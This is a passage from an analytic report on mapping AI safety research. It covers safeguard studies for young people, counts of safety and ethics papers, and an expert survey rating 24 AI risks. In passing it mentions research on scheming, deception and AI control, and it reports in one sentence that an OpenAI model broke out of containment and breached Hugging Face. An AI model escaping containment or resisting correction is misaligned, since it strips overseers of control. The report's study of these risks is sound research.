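In their data, harm occurred more often alongside deployment failures, governance failures and misuse than alongside defects in the model. This finding is provisional, because the coders agreed only moderately about types of failure (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 0.80 is the usual minimum for firm conclusions). If it holds, a map with attack success as its only column would make content filters look well studied and have no place for studies of consent checks or human confirmation. People might then conclude that filters are the main safeguard available.

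A proxy can also misrepresent what it stands for. Saha and colleagues describe classifiers for detecting sexual risk that developers had trained on conversations with adults posing as minors. The classifiers performed poorly on young people's real private conversations on Instagram.

It is probably best to include proxies but keep them in separate columns. Saran and White note that gap maps typically cover outcomes along the whole causal chain, from early to final effects. A map of AI safeguards could run from test results to incidents to harm, so readers could see how many studies measured outcomes at each stage.

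### A trial grid

The following grid sorts a few real studies by safeguard and outcome. It is only an illustration, so a blank cell is not evidence of a gap.

| Safeguard | Attack success rate | Incidents | User harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filters | 2025 test on young people's conversations, if the column is widened | | |
| Crisis detection and referral | Test with simulated teenage crises, if the column is widened | Character.AI death, but with no safeguard to code | |
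| Tutoring that holds back answers | | | Classroom study of step-by-step writing help; possibly Heldreth and colleagues |

The writing study is easy to code because its safeguard, users and outcome are all clear. As a safeguard, the AI tool gave students step-by-step help with their writing instead of complete answers. Saha and colleagues report that weaker students came to rely on the tool more, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

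The 2025 test of content filters has an obvious row but no exact column. Even the best filter missed about one in three risky interactions between young people and generative AI, but this isn't an attack success rate because nobody was trying to defeat the filters. White and colleagues advise broadening a category in such cases rather than adding a new one, and "failures on tests" would cover both missed interactions and successful attacks. But the broader column would mix two quite different properties, ordinary accuracy and resistance to deliberate attacks.

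For the crisis test, even the choice of row is uncertain. Researchers presented companion chatbots with simulated teenagers in crisis, and the chatbots responded inappropriately in nearly 80% of cases and suggested sources of help in only 10%. The researchers did not add or remove a safeguard. One coder might file the study under crisis referral because the chatbots rarely made referrals, while another might exclude it as a study of a risk rather than a safeguard.

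Walker and colleagues include a 2026 study by Heldreth and colleagues, in which American high school students learned more from an interactive AI tool than from a digital textbook, immediately and several days later. The study is strong evidence about the tool, but it doesn't show whether the tool is safer than an ordinary chatbot, because the comparison was with a textbook. The result is also a benefit, which looks odd under the heading "user harm". A neutral heading such as "learning", like "housing stability" on the homelessness map, could cover both good and bad results.

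Another 2026 study, by Contractor and Reyes, fits no row of the map because it tests a way of using AI, not a safeguard. In an exploratory analysis, college students who mainly used AI to draft essays wrote better ones while they had it, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote without it. This outcome is highly relevant to safety in education, but a map of safeguards would exclude the study and, for the same reason, many of the best studies of AI's effects on people.

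### Existing maps of safeguards and specific harms

Several publications have part of what a gap map of AI safety would need. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) contains counts for dozens of safety strategies, including 97 for constrained and risk-averse reinforcement learning and 2 for locking a model's capabilities behind a password. The strategies could serve as rows, but the paper doesn't match them with outcomes. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in AI, sorts technical safeguards by stage of development and leaves out alignment methods. 3ie's gap maps do have outcomes, but the entries in the *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* category are mostly older studies of software that helps doctors make decisions. They treat AI as the intervention, not as a source of harm.

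The closest thing to a gap map on a specific AI harm is Saha and colleagues' October 2026 work on young people. They searched eight publication venues, screened 735 records and kept 100 empirical studies. They linked each risk to the countermeasures meant to address it, classified the countermeasures with the MIT mitigation taxonomy, and recorded how far each had progressed.

| Furthest stage reached | Links between a risk and a countermeasure (of 80) | Risks (of 36) |
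|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 40 | 11 |
| Designed | 1 | 1 |
| Implemented | 25 | 9 |
| Evaluated | 14 | 10 |
| No countermeasure | | 5 |

Half of the links rest on proposals alone, and only 18% rest on an evaluation. The evaluations often measured accuracy or task completion rather than whether young people were safer. The exact totals deserve some caution, since Saha and colleagues elsewhere count 34 risks and describe the secondary use of children's data as the only risk without a proposed countermeasure.

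Saha and colleagues' matrix pairs countermeasures with risks instead of measured outcomes, and it includes untried ideas, which a Campbell map of effectiveness would exclude. It also covers a narrow literature, with 71 of the 100 studies coming from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. One person did most of the screening and coding. No study offered a countermeasure under model alignment. Saha and colleagues take this as a sign that the researchers who study children aren't the ones who work on the models. That seems plausible, but they also didn't search the machine learning conferences where most alignment research appears.

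In education, Walker and colleagues come closest to a gap map because they count causal studies by outcome, but they do not cross outcomes with safeguards. The University of Sydney's *Australia lacks evidence on GenAI in schools, landmark global review finds* (2026) describes a review of 271 studies from more than 45 countries. The reviewers found little about deeper learning, self-regulation or long-term development, and only four of the studies were Australian. *Beyond the Benefits* (Bernstein, Rahman and Sharifi, 2025) is a systematic review of the harms of generative AI in computing education. It identifies neglected harms and groups of students but does not present the evidence as a grid.

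No gap map of chatbots' harms to mental health seems to exist. Reviewers have mostly studied chatbots as treatments. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* is a scoping review of earlier reviews, most of them about depression and anxiety, and it found too few studies comparing chatbots with face-to-face therapy. *AI-enabled and comparator digital interventions for adolescent mental health (2020–2025)* covers only 19 studies. Neither review would cover a person harmed by a general-purpose chatbot not offered as therapy.

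Starting with young people would probably be the quickest way to make a first gap map of AI safeguards. Someone could take the 14 evaluated links from Saha and colleagues, record what the researchers measured for each, and add any safeguard trials from the collection that Walker and colleagues reviewed.

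## Scoping reviews and counts of AI safety papers

Counts of research papers are better evidence than lists of risks of which topics are under-studied, because they show what people have worked on rather than what worries them. Several teams have reviewed or counted AI safety papers since 2025. Their results differ considerably, mostly because the teams define safety research differently and search for it in different places.

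### How a scoping review of AI safety works

Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the extra work that shortcuts in building software create later. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on such shortcuts in AI systems, following the PRISMA-ScR checklist for scoping reviews. They asked which kinds of debt researchers have described, how these relate to safety and security, and what engineers can do about them.

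They searched four databases (the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore, Scopus and Springer) for papers from 2015 to late 2025 that combined a term for AI with a term for debt. The debt terms included "smell", which programmers use for a sign of bad design. That term probably also brought in papers on electronic noses. The searches returned 1,351 records, or 1,236 without duplicates. They rejected 997 of these because the title or abstract was irrelevant or the full text was unavailable, read the other 239 in full and kept 60.

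Two of the researchers then read the 60 papers and labelled each recurring problem that looked like a form of debt. They merged their 101 labels into 31 types of debt and sorted these into seven groups by root cause. One type, data debt, covers poor or badly documented data. In their example, a bank renames fields in its transaction records without telling anyone, and its fraud detector misreads the data and flags honest customers. Tukur and colleagues cite 27 sources for data debt but only two for the use of incompatible machine learning libraries in one system.

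They linked the 31 types to 6 safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities, and collected 34 guidelines, 8 on safety and 26 on security. The search had no terms for safety or security, so it found only papers that treat these problems as debt, and would have missed one that described the same failure as a lack of robustness. The counts therefore don't show that researchers neglect safety in favour of security.

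Reviewers can reduce this dependence on vocabulary by following citations, as the MIT repository's team did. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a scoping review of the risks that AI assistants pose to people other than their users, also includes a citation search.

In studying AI safety for young people, Saha and colleagues followed PRISMA, the checklist for systematic reviews, but much of their work was charting. They recorded whether each claim they extracted was a study's own observation, a participant's worry, a consequence the study's authors expected, or a point taken from earlier literature. Without these labels, a parent's fear and an observed injury would look the same in a table. The counts still measure which concerns appear in the literature, not how often the harms occur.

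Saha and colleagues found no evidence on several risks in an existing taxonomy of risks to young people, including financial exploitation, content about disordered eating and long-term effects on development. They suggest that fraud and public health researchers may be studying some of these risks and publishing elsewhere. A broader search might find that work, but would be less likely to find studies of long-term effects, which take years.

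### What conference papers on AI safety are about

Silva's classification of conference papers covers much more of the literature in less depth. It includes 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences:

- machine learning: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI
- language processing: ACL, EMNLP and NAACL
- ethics and society: FAccT, AIES and EAAMO

Silva defined safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems to guard against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Silva took this narrow definition from the frameworks in which leading AI companies set out the risks they will act on. Research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, counted as ethics, and work on making narrower models robust or explainable counted as reliability. Everything else was classed as general machine learning.

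In the first stage, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek assigned each paper to one of the four classes, with instructions to choose safety or ethics when in doubt. This left 8,374 papers. In the second stage, a related model judged how central safety or ethics was to each paper and removed those where it was only a minor point, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The model also gave each paper one main topic and recorded its methods and evidence.

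| Main topic | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work internally) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check) | 113 | 5.2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 | 0.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control (limiting the harm an uncooperative AI could do) | 2 | 0.1% |
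| Biological risk | 1 | under 0.1% |
| AI welfare | 1 | under 0.1% |

At most about 1% of safety papers use evidence from participants, and the same is true of evidence from deployed systems and from audits. Among ethics papers, the shares are about 10% for participants and about 5% each for deployed systems and audits.

Silva also found that only 11% of safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, because a paper mainly about harm to a group usually counts as ethics. Silva was mainly interested in racism against Black people, and had the model separately record how each abstract describes racial harm, a measure that depends less on whether the abstract is classed as safety or ethics. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the harm in the language of safety. No safety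 abstract names Black communities.

To test the coding, Silva had a model from a different family recode samples of the papers. The two models agreed closely on which papers to keep, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but much less on whether a concern was central to a paper, at 0.46. One author reviewed 131 labels on which the models disagreed and agreed with the original model on 96. Agreement on broad groups of topics was good, at 0.83, so the large shares are probably about right. The counts of one or two papers are much less certain, since a few mistakes could multiply them.

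### How the definition of safety changes the results

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, used a much broader definition. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of academic work, for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates, selecting papers that stated a need for safe AI as part of their motivation and had lessons beyond a single application.

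Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was noise and outliers, which covers models that fail when their data contain errors or unusual cases. The smallest was undesirable behaviour, which includes papers on AI systems that resist correction and on existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is much broader than existential risk and continues older traditions of safety engineering.

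The search terms probably influenced this ranking. "Robust" is the usual word for a method that tolerates noisy data, so searching for it finds many papers on noise. Under Silva's definition, most of these papers would belong to the reliability class. Silva's count would therefore exclude most of the largest category in *AI Safety for Everyone*, even if both teams had read the same papers.

They also read papers from different periods. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ended their search on 1 November 2023. In Silva's data, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, and 85% of the total appeared in 2024 or 2025. *AI Safety for Everyone* is good evidence that researchers had long used "safety" for many kinds of engineering, but it provides little evidence about the balance of topics since language models came to dominate the field.

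The papers collected by Roytburg and Miller (2025) in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* allow a more direct test of the definition. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, most of which Silva also covered. They kept papers that matched at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model classified as relevant, then used the keywords to sort these into 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Silva matched 4,317 of their papers to the newer dataset and compared the labels.

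| Label from Roytburg and Miller | Papers matched | Ethics in Silva's data | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 10% | 27% | 31% | 32% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18% | 19% | 45% | 18% |

The two teams largely agree about what ethics is, but Silva counts only about a quarter of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety research. Silva attributes the difference mainly to work on robustness, uncertainty and explainability, which Roytburg and Miller include. This choice also affects how large safety research appears relative to ethics. Roytburg and Miller's data has almost equal numbers of safety and ethics papers, while Silva's has nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers.

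Ethics can be defined in different ways too. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, a later map by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, takes all its ethics papers from two conferences, FAccT and AIES. By Silva's count, about two-thirds of ethics papers appear at machine learning and language conferences instead. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML are about privacy, so a collection drawn only from FAccT and AIES probably contains too little privacy research.

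### Do safety and ethics researchers study the same problems?

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* compares 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 ethics papers. The totals are similar because of how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh assembled the collection, so they don't show that the fields are equally large.

Ethics and safety papers shared several concerns, including models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Ethics papers were almost alone in discussing the involvement of affected people in design and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions. Almost all coverage of machine unlearning, which removes information from a trained model, and of monitoring a model's written reasoning was in safety papers.

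Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also had a language model score each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both. They classified 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". That label is too strong, because they describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring applies it to any paper with little content about the other field. A paper on the internal circuits of a language model may leave out fairness simply because fairness is outside its topic.

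The scores were also hard to assign. When the authors rated 272 papers themselves, the initial kappa was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations where the scores differed and changed their own ratings when convinced, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of this improvement must come from the authors moving their ratings toward the model's.

Roytburg and Miller have firmer evidence of a divide because they looked at who works with whom. About 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. These figures depend on the keyword labels, but they don't require judging how seriously a paper engages with an argument.

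### Research on deployed systems

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) asked whether companies and universities study AI after its release. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Most came from OpenAlex, an open index of research, and they added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research.

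One comparison of company and university papers found that company research concentrates on alignment and pre-release testing, while universities do most of the work on ethics and bias. Its best-known finding is that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers deal with high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

The percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, including those about making models more capable. Among safety papers alone, roughly one in six touches on at least one of these subjects, based on a calculation from the published tables. The team identified the subjects by keyword. Their listed terms for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could easily miss a paper about patients or diagnosis. The keywords also matched papers that weren't about safety, and only 18% of the papers that matched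 the finance keywords were about safety or reliability.

After dividing credit among institutions, Strauss and colleagues found the equivalent of 22 papers on behavioural subjects such as persuasion and flattery by chatbots. None covered addiction or people's relationships with chatbots. Only four papers in the database were about moderation and filtering, although companies use both widely. The search needs repeating because it ended in March 2025, before much of the current attention to AI companions.

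Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. They also discuss a simpler cause, which is that outside researchers mostly can't get companies' records of how people use their products. Their data can't distinguish this cause from the other two.

### What the counts leave out

| Count | Safety papers | Where the papers came from | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
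| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 | Two academic indexes, plus citations | Most preprints, forum posts, anything after November 2023 |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2,874 | Twelve conferences | Preprints, journals |
| Strauss and colleagues | 1,178 | Five companies and six universities | Other institutions, system cards |
| *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* | 1,780 | An earlier collection, plus 35 laboratories and researchers | Much forum discussion |
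| Silva | 2,182 | Main tracks of ten conferences | Preprints, journals, workshops, company reports |

These omissions matter most for research on catastrophic risks. Silva found only 28 papers (1.3%) on control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, and biological risk combined, and remarks that the dangers cited in the field's public case are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work. This describes the main conference tracks fairly, but it is weak evidence that researchers neglect these dangers, because they publish much of this work elsewhere.

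Companies usually report tests for dangerous capabilities in system cards, the documents they release with new models. Silva left out company reports, and Strauss and colleagues searched company websites but excluded system cards. Silva also left out the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where one would expect to find many capability tests.

Much of the theoretical work on AI safety appears first on two online discussion sites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call them central platforms for parts of the field and acknowledge that their 2025 review is incomplete without them. For the later map, they added papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and the collection grew from 383 papers to 1,780. The map also covers another twenty months, so the new sources don't account for all of the growth, but a review limited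 to journals and conferences clearly misses a great deal.

Including everything would create other problems. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they lack peer review and because the same paper may appear again at a conference. Forum posts are even harder to count, since a post may be a full research paper or a few paragraphs of speculation. A team could reasonably report them separately to show how much they change the totals.

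### Gaps that appear under several definitions

The shortage of evidence from people and deployed systems is the most consistent finding, and it holds even when safety and ethics papers are counted together. Silva's two groups together contain 6,408 papers, of which about 7% use data from participants, 3% use evidence from deployed systems and 3% use audits. These shares are several times higher than for safety alone, but still low. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used a much broader definition and also found relatively little real-world testing of robots and other physical AI systems. Saha and colleagues searched mainly in human-computer interaction, where studies with participants are normal, and still found that most safeguards had never been evaluated.

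All these teams relied mostly on computing research, so studies in medical, legal or education journals could fill part of the gap. Unpublished company research could fill more of it, but would not help anyone outside the companies.

The safety of groups of AI systems also seems under-studied, though the evidence is thinner. It is the main topic of 19 of Silva's safety papers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, it is the rarest of 15 themes, with six papers. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for themes only in the 163 papers that engaged with the other field or combined the two, so there may be many more papers on the topic among the other 3,392.

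Emotional dependence on chatbots is a plausible third gap. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on it at the institutions they covered. Saha and colleagues found proposed safeguards, such as natural stopping points in conversations and encouragement to contact friends, but no study had followed users long enough to learn whether the safeguards reduce attachment.

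## Expert ratings of the repository's 24 risks

The MIT AI Risk Repository shows which risks people write about, but not how likely or severe those risks are. In June 2026, members of the repository's team published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey in which 272 experts in 37 countries rated the likelihood and severity of the 24 risk subdomains. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. They also rated some rarely listed risks about as highly as some that most frameworks mention. The percentages depend heavily on how the team defined a catastrophe and on who answered.

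### How the study worked

The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

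For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who expected a few deaths but saw a small chance of much greater harm might give 70 points to substantial, 25 to severe and 5 to catastrophic.

Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team left these efforts vague because it feared that details such as a percentage of GDP would sway the answers. It acknowledges that experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

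A catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable intangible harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The full scale covered ten types of harm. According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, the team told experts to base their ratings on whichever type reached the highest level.

### What the experts answered

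The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Subdomain | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
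| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), cyberattacks and weapons (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and worse jobs (11%), and concentration of power (11%). All 24 risks stayed above 5%.

The order of the top five risks means little because only 0.05 points separate them. The team calculated each average by numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and weighting them by probability. This treats the steps between levels as equal, although "substantial" means 1 to 99 deaths and "severe" means up to a million. Ranking by the chance of catastrophe would push false information out of the top five, because AI pursuing its own goals and environmental harm are both rated at about 17%. The environmental figure is less certain than the others because it comes from *How AI could damage the planet and break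 society before 2030*, an article in the trade publication PPC Land, which elsewhere misreports the experts' main concerns.

The count of 18 risks is also uncertain. The interval for false information extends below 10%, and the intervals for other risks with averages just above 10% probably do too. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and acknowledge that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it.

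Averages can also hide disagreement. If four-fifths of a panel put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the rest put it at 60%, the average is 16%, an estimate that no one on the panel gave. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of the extreme outcomes.

The experts also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who should address it. They rated AI users and other affected people as the most vulnerable, and information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. They assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

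Experts disagreed about responsibility partly because they understood the word differently. One expert rated regulators as having little responsibility for fraud, arguing that judges aren't responsible for crimes either. The team's definition combined an actor's duty to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm, and a regulator could score very differently on each.

### Are rarely listed risks serious?

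The next table compares the ratings with the share of the repository's documents that mention each risk. The entry "5–10%" covers risks that stayed above 5% with mitigation but were not among the five above 10%.

| Subdomain | Documents that mention it | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 21% | 12% |
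| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | 17% | 9% |
| Dangerous capabilities | between 21% and 56% | 21.5% | 12% |
| Governance failure | 27% | 14% | 5–10% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 17% | 7% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | over 5% | 5–10% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | over 5% | 5–10% |

Experts worry about some risks that few documents mention. Nearly three times as many documents mention cyberattacks and weapons as mention competitive dynamics, yet experts rated the two equally severe on average. Only 16% of documents mention damage to the information ecosystem, but 21.6% of the experts chose it as one of their three greatest concerns, the same share as chose dangerous capabilities. Every expert could choose from all 24 risks.

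The evidence on multi-agent risks is weaker. Experts did not place them among the five most severe risks or the five that stay above 10% with mitigation. But 109 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in them, compared with 84 for cyberattacks and weapons, so a risk with few framework entries can still have many people who feel able to judge it. One of these experts regarded multi-agent systems mainly as a catalyst for other risks. Another feared that people would come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents and be unable to switch them off when something went wrong.

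The rating for AI welfare is close to meaningless. None of the ten types of harm was harm to an AI system, so the team asked experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. The experts also had different concerns in mind, which a single number cannot represent. One thought the risk would almost certainly not materialize, but that if AI systems could suffer, their suffering might far exceed that of all factory farming. Another worried mostly that people would make harmful decisions because they wrongly believed AI systems had welfare.

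Saeri and colleagues leave AI welfare out of their main charts and warn readers not to take its low rating as a judgement that it is unimportant. But they still include it in their finding that all 24 risks exceed 5%. That claim would be safer if it covered only the other 23.

### Who took part

The team emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. It also published a self-nomination form and approached others through professional networks. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy.

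Of the 826 people invited from the database or by nomination, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 of the 272 experts (40%) presumably came through the form or professional networks, where the team could not track response rates. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried about it than other AI researchers. Among those who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America and only two were from Africa.

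Experts rated only risks in their own subjects, which may have raised the figures further, since people often specialise in a risk because they consider it serious. The risks are also harder to compare because a different group rated each one. The high rating for environmental harm comes from the smallest group, 34 people.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They chose specialists because general forecasters would not know enough to distinguish 24 technical risks, but they note that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting. They defend their results by saying that the averages broadly agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a weak test, because an estimate of 15% would pass if the forecasters' figure were anywhere above 1.5%.

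The experts might also give different answers now. They responded in autumn 2025, months before an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentioned the incident when it covered the study in July.

### How far answers moved between rounds

Saeri and colleagues do not report how much the ratings changed between rounds. This is a significant omission, because the main reason to run three rounds is to let experts correct misunderstandings and respond to one another's arguments. If the ratings hardly changed, the study is close to an ordinary survey. If they converged, readers need to know whether experts were persuaded by good arguments or wanted to agree with the group.

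The published comments show that some experts reconsidered their ratings. One changed the scores for competitive dynamics after reading that a race could lead developers to cut corners on safety. Others read the objections and kept their answers. The team selected these comments as illustrations, so the comments don't show how common either response was.

Two features of the survey could have affected how much experts changed their answers between rounds. It filled in each expert's earlier answers automatically, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. It also showed experts AI-generated summaries of the comments along with the originals, and a summary that emphasised one side could have influenced people who read only the summary. Of the 272 experts, 58 did not complete all three rounds. The team has put its data online, so someone else could probably calculate the changes.

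### A million deaths or $100 billion

An outcome could count as catastrophic because of deaths, money or intangible harm, so the percentages are not estimates of the chance of mass death. If experts gave a risk a 15% chance of costing $100 billion and a 1% chance of killing a million people, the study would report about 15%.

The two thresholds are far from equivalent. Dividing $100 billion by a million deaths gives $100,000 per death, much less than the value governments of rich countries usually place on a life when they assess safety rules. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, this would count as a catastrophe, even in a future that was good for society overall.

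Experts also seem to have applied the financial threshold differently. One treated it as $20 billion a year, presumably by dividing $100 billion over five years, and wrote that AI scams already exceeded it. The question did not specify whether to add up losses over the five years. This expert also doubted that even expensive measures could bring the losses below the threshold. Most of the panel can't have agreed with that, because fraud is not among the five risks that stay above 10% with mitigation.

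News coverage can easily obscure the distinction between deaths and financial losses. The first sentence of Axios' article describes a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions" and doesn't mention financial losses.

The threshold also weakens a comparison with other industries. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The frameworks it cites are American guidelines on dam safety. An engineer who estimates the chance that a dam will fail is considering a single, well-defined event, whereas the AI experts could have been thinking of anything from a pandemic to a wave of layoffs.

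Saeri and colleagues reply that they needed one scale to compare such varied harms. They tested it on six experts and raised the financial threshold from $10 billion, because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. They accept that experts may have focused on money because it is easy to quantify, and that the levels may not match across types of harm. They think fixing this would take a separate Delphi study on the scale. A simpler improvement would be to ask separately about the chance of a million deaths.

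### Overlapping risks

If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, the event could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. Experts gave the two risks almost the same chance of catastrophe, and many may have had the same scenarios in mind for both. The 18 risks given a chance above 10% are therefore not all separate dangers.

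For the same reason, nobody should combine the percentages. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If every catastrophe came from a few scenarios that each counted towards many of the risks, the overall chance might be little higher than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The researchers did not ask experts for an overall figure, and they warn in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) against calculating one from the separate risks.

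Risks that cause other risks are especially hard to rate. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* (Burnham), Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, describes competitive dynamics as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a race leads a company to release a model that helps someone attack a power grid, an expert could blame the race, the model's capabilities, the attacker or all three.

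The panel had no common rule for rating risks that contribute to other risks. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it directly causes other harms. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating because its effects belonged under other risks. The high rating for competitive dynamics may partly reflect how many experts took the first approach, so it is weaker evidence of a separate danger than it looks.

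### What the ratings leave out about research

The experts estimated how bad each risk could be. The survey did not cover which mitigations work, what they cost, how hard each risk is to reduce, what researchers already know or what another study might add. Saeri and colleagues state that their ranking reflects perceived danger and is not a cost-benefit analysis, so a high rating alone does not make a risk a research priority.

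The difference between the two scenarios may not show how much can be done about a risk. With mitigation, experts rated catastrophe from competitive dynamics about 10 percentage points less likely, but catastrophe from environmental harm only about 5 points less likely. Saeri and colleagues caution that a large reduction could mean that experts consider a risk easier to address, that work on it is already under way, or that its rating had further to fall. The mitigation scenario is also about organisations adopting cost-effective measures, many of which may need no new research.

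## What a thin cell in a map can and cannot show

A thin cell is a category or grid cell with few or no items. It is sometimes a sign that researchers have neglected a subject, as readers often assume, but a zero in a list of risks is evidence of something different from a zero in an archive of laws. The table compares five of the maps.

| Map | Unit counted | Corpus | Who coded | What a zero means | What would make the zero misleading |
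|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Risk entry | 74 general frameworks in English | People, usually one per entry | No general framework lists the risk | Specialists discuss it in documents that the rules exclude |
| MIT mitigation map | Mitigation | 13 hand-picked frameworks | People | None of the 13 recommends the safeguard | Companies already use it, or other documents recommend it |
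| MIT governance map | Law, bill or standard | About 1,000 documents, mostly American | A language model | No AI-specific document in the archive mentions the risk | A general law covers it, or the model overlooked a passage |
| AI and equity map | Study | Records from 19 databases | A language model, with samples checked by people | The search found no study of that issue in that area | The model left out a code, or the filtered version hides the study |
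| Silva's conference count | Paper | Ten computing conferences | Language models | No safety paper has the subject as its main topic | The work appears in preprints, company reports or other fields |

A cell can also be thin because the data is old. The MIT AI Risk Initiative based its current governance map on a copy of the archive from 23 March 2026, so a risk that legislators first took up that summer would still have a zero on the map.

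Some items also never reach a cell. Slattery and colleagues left 219 of the repository's 1,725 entries without a subdomain, because their descriptions lacked detail or did not fit the definition of risk. If two or three of these had been assigned to AI welfare, the count for that subdomain could have doubled.

### Five explanations and how to check them

At least five explanations can account for a thin cell, and several may apply at once.

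| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Nobody has worked on the topic | Search for that topic alone, in more places, and ask specialists |
| The search missed the work | Take relevant documents that are known to exist, and see whether the search and the inclusion rules would have let them in |
| The category is narrow or new | Find out when the team added it, recode older items, and see what happens when it is merged with a neighbouring category |
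| The work has another label | Search the neighbouring categories, and use the vocabulary of other fields |
| The question is not worth studying, or nobody can study it yet | Ask which result would change a decision, and whether anyone could measure it |

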